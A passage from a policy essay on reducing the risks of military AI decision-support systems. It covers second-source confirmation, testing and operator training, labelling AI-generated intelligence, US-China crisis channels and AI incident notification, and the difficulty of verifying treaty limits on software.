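A rule that officers must confirm a warning from a separate source would address false alarms more directly. The layers of human authorisation that Chernavskikh and Palayer suggested for nuclear use would also need such sources. In 1979, satellites and radars served this purpose when they showed that a NORAD warning was false. American missile-warning staff already follow a principle called dual phenomenology, which means looking for the same attack on two different kinds of sensor, usually infrared satellites that detect the heat of a launch and radars that track the missile later.

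An equivalent rule for decision-support software might forbid sending ships or aircraft because of an AI assessment until someone has checked the original intercept or image. Governments in A Coruña agreed that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the degree of human involvement should depend on matters such as the operator's training and fatigue. The REAIM text does not require a check of the original material, a minimum review time or a second source.

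A required check against a second source may be impossible when it is most needed. If an enemy destroys radars, as Purple State did in the CSIS game, it also removes the second source, and the leader must then waive the rule or do nothing. Officers may also treat the check as a formality and collect two signatures without consulting two sources, because signatures are easier to get.

Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, has long urged nuclear powers to give their leaders more time to decide. One way is to give up launch on warning. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike will be reluctant to do that, whatever it thinks of AI. Spending money to make those missiles harder to destroy might therefore give leaders more time than a rule about software would, and it would also help when a false alarm came from human error or a faulty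 chip.

### Testing and training

Proposals to test software and train its users attract little opposition, perhaps because governments can do both without a rival's cooperation. In A Coruña, governments recommended testing each system to a standard that matches its risks and recording the uses for which it has passed. They also recommended training operators and everyone in their chain of command in a system's limits, with a period of practice before they use it in operations. These steps address technical failure and automation bias.

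The West Point experiment partly supports training, but it also suggests that testing could make officers too trusting, because the cadets deferred more to advisers described as well tested. An officer who hears that software has passed its tests may stop asking what the tests covered.

For that reason, the recommendation to tie each system to defined uses could be valuable. It suits a program that recognises radars in photographs better than it suits a general chatbot. A defence ministry might approve a chatbot for summarising documents, but an analyst could then ask it what a ship is carrying. Governments meeting in A Coruña also acknowledged that AI may improve faster than the methods for checking it, so a certificate could describe an earlier version of the system.

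The dialogues recommended that armed forces keep audit trails and report incidents. Civil aviation is an encouraging precedent for incident reporting. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and NASA publishes warnings based on what it learns. Reporting gives them some protection from penalties, so they have a reason to do it. Armed forces could offer similar protection, but they would find it harder to publish the results, because an enemy could use a list of their software's failures to cause more of them.

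No army can test by itself how its software will react to a rival's. Governments meeting in A Coruña encouraged joint table-top exercises, in which officers talk through an invented crisis. If rivals took part together, they could discover some dangerous reactions without exchanging code.

### Labels on intelligence that AI produced

The Chinese ship incident suggests a simple remedy, which is to label AI-generated findings in intelligence reports. None of the A Coruña recommendations includes this. The closest is the call for audit trails and documentation, which would help investigators after an incident more than commanders beforehand. Labels would address misperception, particularly when readers mistake several versions of one claim for independent evidence.

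A requirement to declare the use of AI in intelligence reports would extend an existing practice, because American agencies have already tightened their rules on describing sources. They did so after the failures that preceded the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the years before the invasion, US defence intelligence circulated almost a hundred reports from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, whose claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories were false. Many readers did not realise how much of the case against Iraq depended on him, and American agencies had almost no direct access to him because German intelligence controlled it.

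Labelling a text "AI" may not make readers much more careful, since the West Point cadets deferred to human and machine advisers about equally. A more useful label would show whether software had translated the text, summarised it or judged what it meant, and whether a person had checked the result against the original, so that a commander could ask specific questions.

Labels could also become so common that nobody reads them. If analysts use AI to check the spelling of every report, and every report carries the same warning, a report that lists a cargo the AI invented will look like the rest. Labels also help only if people keep them when they copy or summarize a report. An officer who condenses ten reports into a page for a minister may cut the notes about sources first.

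### Hotlines, incident notices and rules for encounters

When a mistake gets past these checks, a government may have to explain itself to a rival that suspects an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, during the Middle East war of June 1967, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft heading towards the area were only going to help the ship. In 1971, the two governments agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation.

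In the 1960s, American and Soviet naval ships and aircraft followed and harassed each other, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet warships on two successive days. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, both navies promised to keep clear of each other's formations, to use agreed signals and not to simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns at a passing ship. Officers met every year to review complaints.

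American officials credited the agreement with a sharp fall in serious incidents. Relations also improved in the early 1970s, which may explain part of the fall, but the annual meetings continued when relations worsened again. The agreement did not stop deliberate acts. In 1988, Soviet vessels bumped two American warships that had entered Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous military systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021).

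The Chinese and American militaries already have comparable arrangements. *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The report mentions no discussion of AI at either meeting, but an officer could use these channels to explain a collision caused by either a person or a program.

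The new channel for AI incidents has a different origin. On 20 September 2026, Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (The Straits Times, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). After Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September, the White House announced an agreement and said officials would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

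On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later. It is unclear whether officials met as planned, because neither AsiaOne nor VOA mentions a separate session of the dialogue.

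The channel seems to be meant mainly for civilian accidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. That would be a military use, and neither government has said the channel covers it. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that AI weapons could come up at later meetings, which suggests they were not a priority in September.

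Neither Triolo's trigger for notification nor Chan's would have covered the incident with the Chinese ship, because no software broke into anything and the operation stopped before anyone was harmed. The United States would have had to volunteer that a chatbot had almost led its forces to board a Chinese vessel, and it had strong reasons not to. States can most easily agree to notify each other of accidents that the other side would discover anyway.

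Triolo also says both governments must first require their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling the other country. Companies often know about a failure before officials do, so the lack of private-sector involvement that The Straits Times notes could leave the channel with little to report. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

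Governments sometimes fail to use working communication channels. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The two militaries had had a hotline for decades, but Pakistan complained that India had not told it immediately, and India publicly acknowledged the accident only two days later. Pakistan did not retaliate. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

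### Shared definitions

Governments meeting in A Coruña also recommended shared understandings of what military AI does, which could reduce misperception. The five nuclear powers recognised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty did similar work, led by China, on a joint glossary of nuclear terms published in 2015. The glossary gave officials common wording, but it did not stop relations between the five from deteriorating.

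CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua still wrote "AI" after the Shenzhen meeting. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than people at almost everything. If the Shenzhen promise covers only such systems, it excludes every decision-support system now in use, such as software that finds trucks in photographs.

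Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis, according to a Reuters report in HuffPost Greece. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not gone into definitions. Trump uses "guardrails" for AI in general, so he probably meant something broader than limits on military AI. Vague wording can help leaders reach an agreement, but officers may then find out during a crisis that the two sides understood it differently.

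### Binding limits and the problem of inspecting software

Supporters of binding rules want commitments that survive a change of government. The United States endorsed the first two REAIM texts but declined to endorse the third after a change of president. A treaty would be harder to abandon, though governments do leave treaties, as the United States did in 2019 when it withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with Russia. The Commission limited its proposal for a binding agreement to nuclear use, while some participants in the Geneva talks wanted to ban AI from targeting systems.

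The American government rejects both the method and the aim. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation on safety at the same summit. But cooperation doesn't have to involve binding rules, and China abstained on the nuclear resolution. Bessent saw no conflict between the promise of human involvement and competition over AI, and he may be right, because the promise as he described it would not slow either country's work.

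A binding rule also raises the question of how a state would know whether a rival was obeying it. Arms control treaties have usually limited objects that inspectors can count. Suppose Arvia has 100 missile launchers and has secretly put forbidden warheads on 5 of them. If Belmark's inspectors check 10 launchers at random, they have about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. After four such visits the chance is about 88 per cent, provided that Arvia can't move the warheads in time. Arvia doesn't know which launchers the inspectors will choose, so it risks being caught if it cheats.

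Now suppose the treaty requires the targeting software at 100 headquarters to wait for an officer's approval, and Arvia has disabled this setting at 5 of them. Staff could restore it while the inspectors were still at the gate, so the inspectors might find no violations however many headquarters they visited.

Engineers can calculate a digital fingerprint of a program and use it later to check that nobody has changed the program. A matching fingerprint shows only that two copies are the same, so both sides would first have to examine the program and agree that it was safe. But a state would then have to show its targeting software to a country it might one day attack, and it could keep a different version on another computer.

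Human judgement is even harder to inspect, because the program's code is the same whether an officer spends half an hour or 20 seconds checking a target before approving it. Records of how long each officer took would be more informative than the code, but the government under inspection would keep those records and could alter them.

States sometimes accept a ban they can't verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme in breach of it. A government that relaxed its guard because of a similar treaty on AI could be worse off than with no treaty. But the convention also made biological weapons disreputable, and no state now openly claims to have them. A ban on launching nuclear weapons without a human order might set a similar standard, and states would give up little by agreeing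 to it, since most leaders want to keep that decision for themselves.

Rules about visible behaviour avoid much of the difficulty of checking compliance. Under the 1972 naval agreement, a captain could see whether a foreign ship had come too close or aimed its guns at him without knowing how its crew had made that decision. Rivals could apply the same approach to drones near a border or uncrewed boats near a warship, but it would not let them check how an analyst in the other side's headquarters uses a chatbot.
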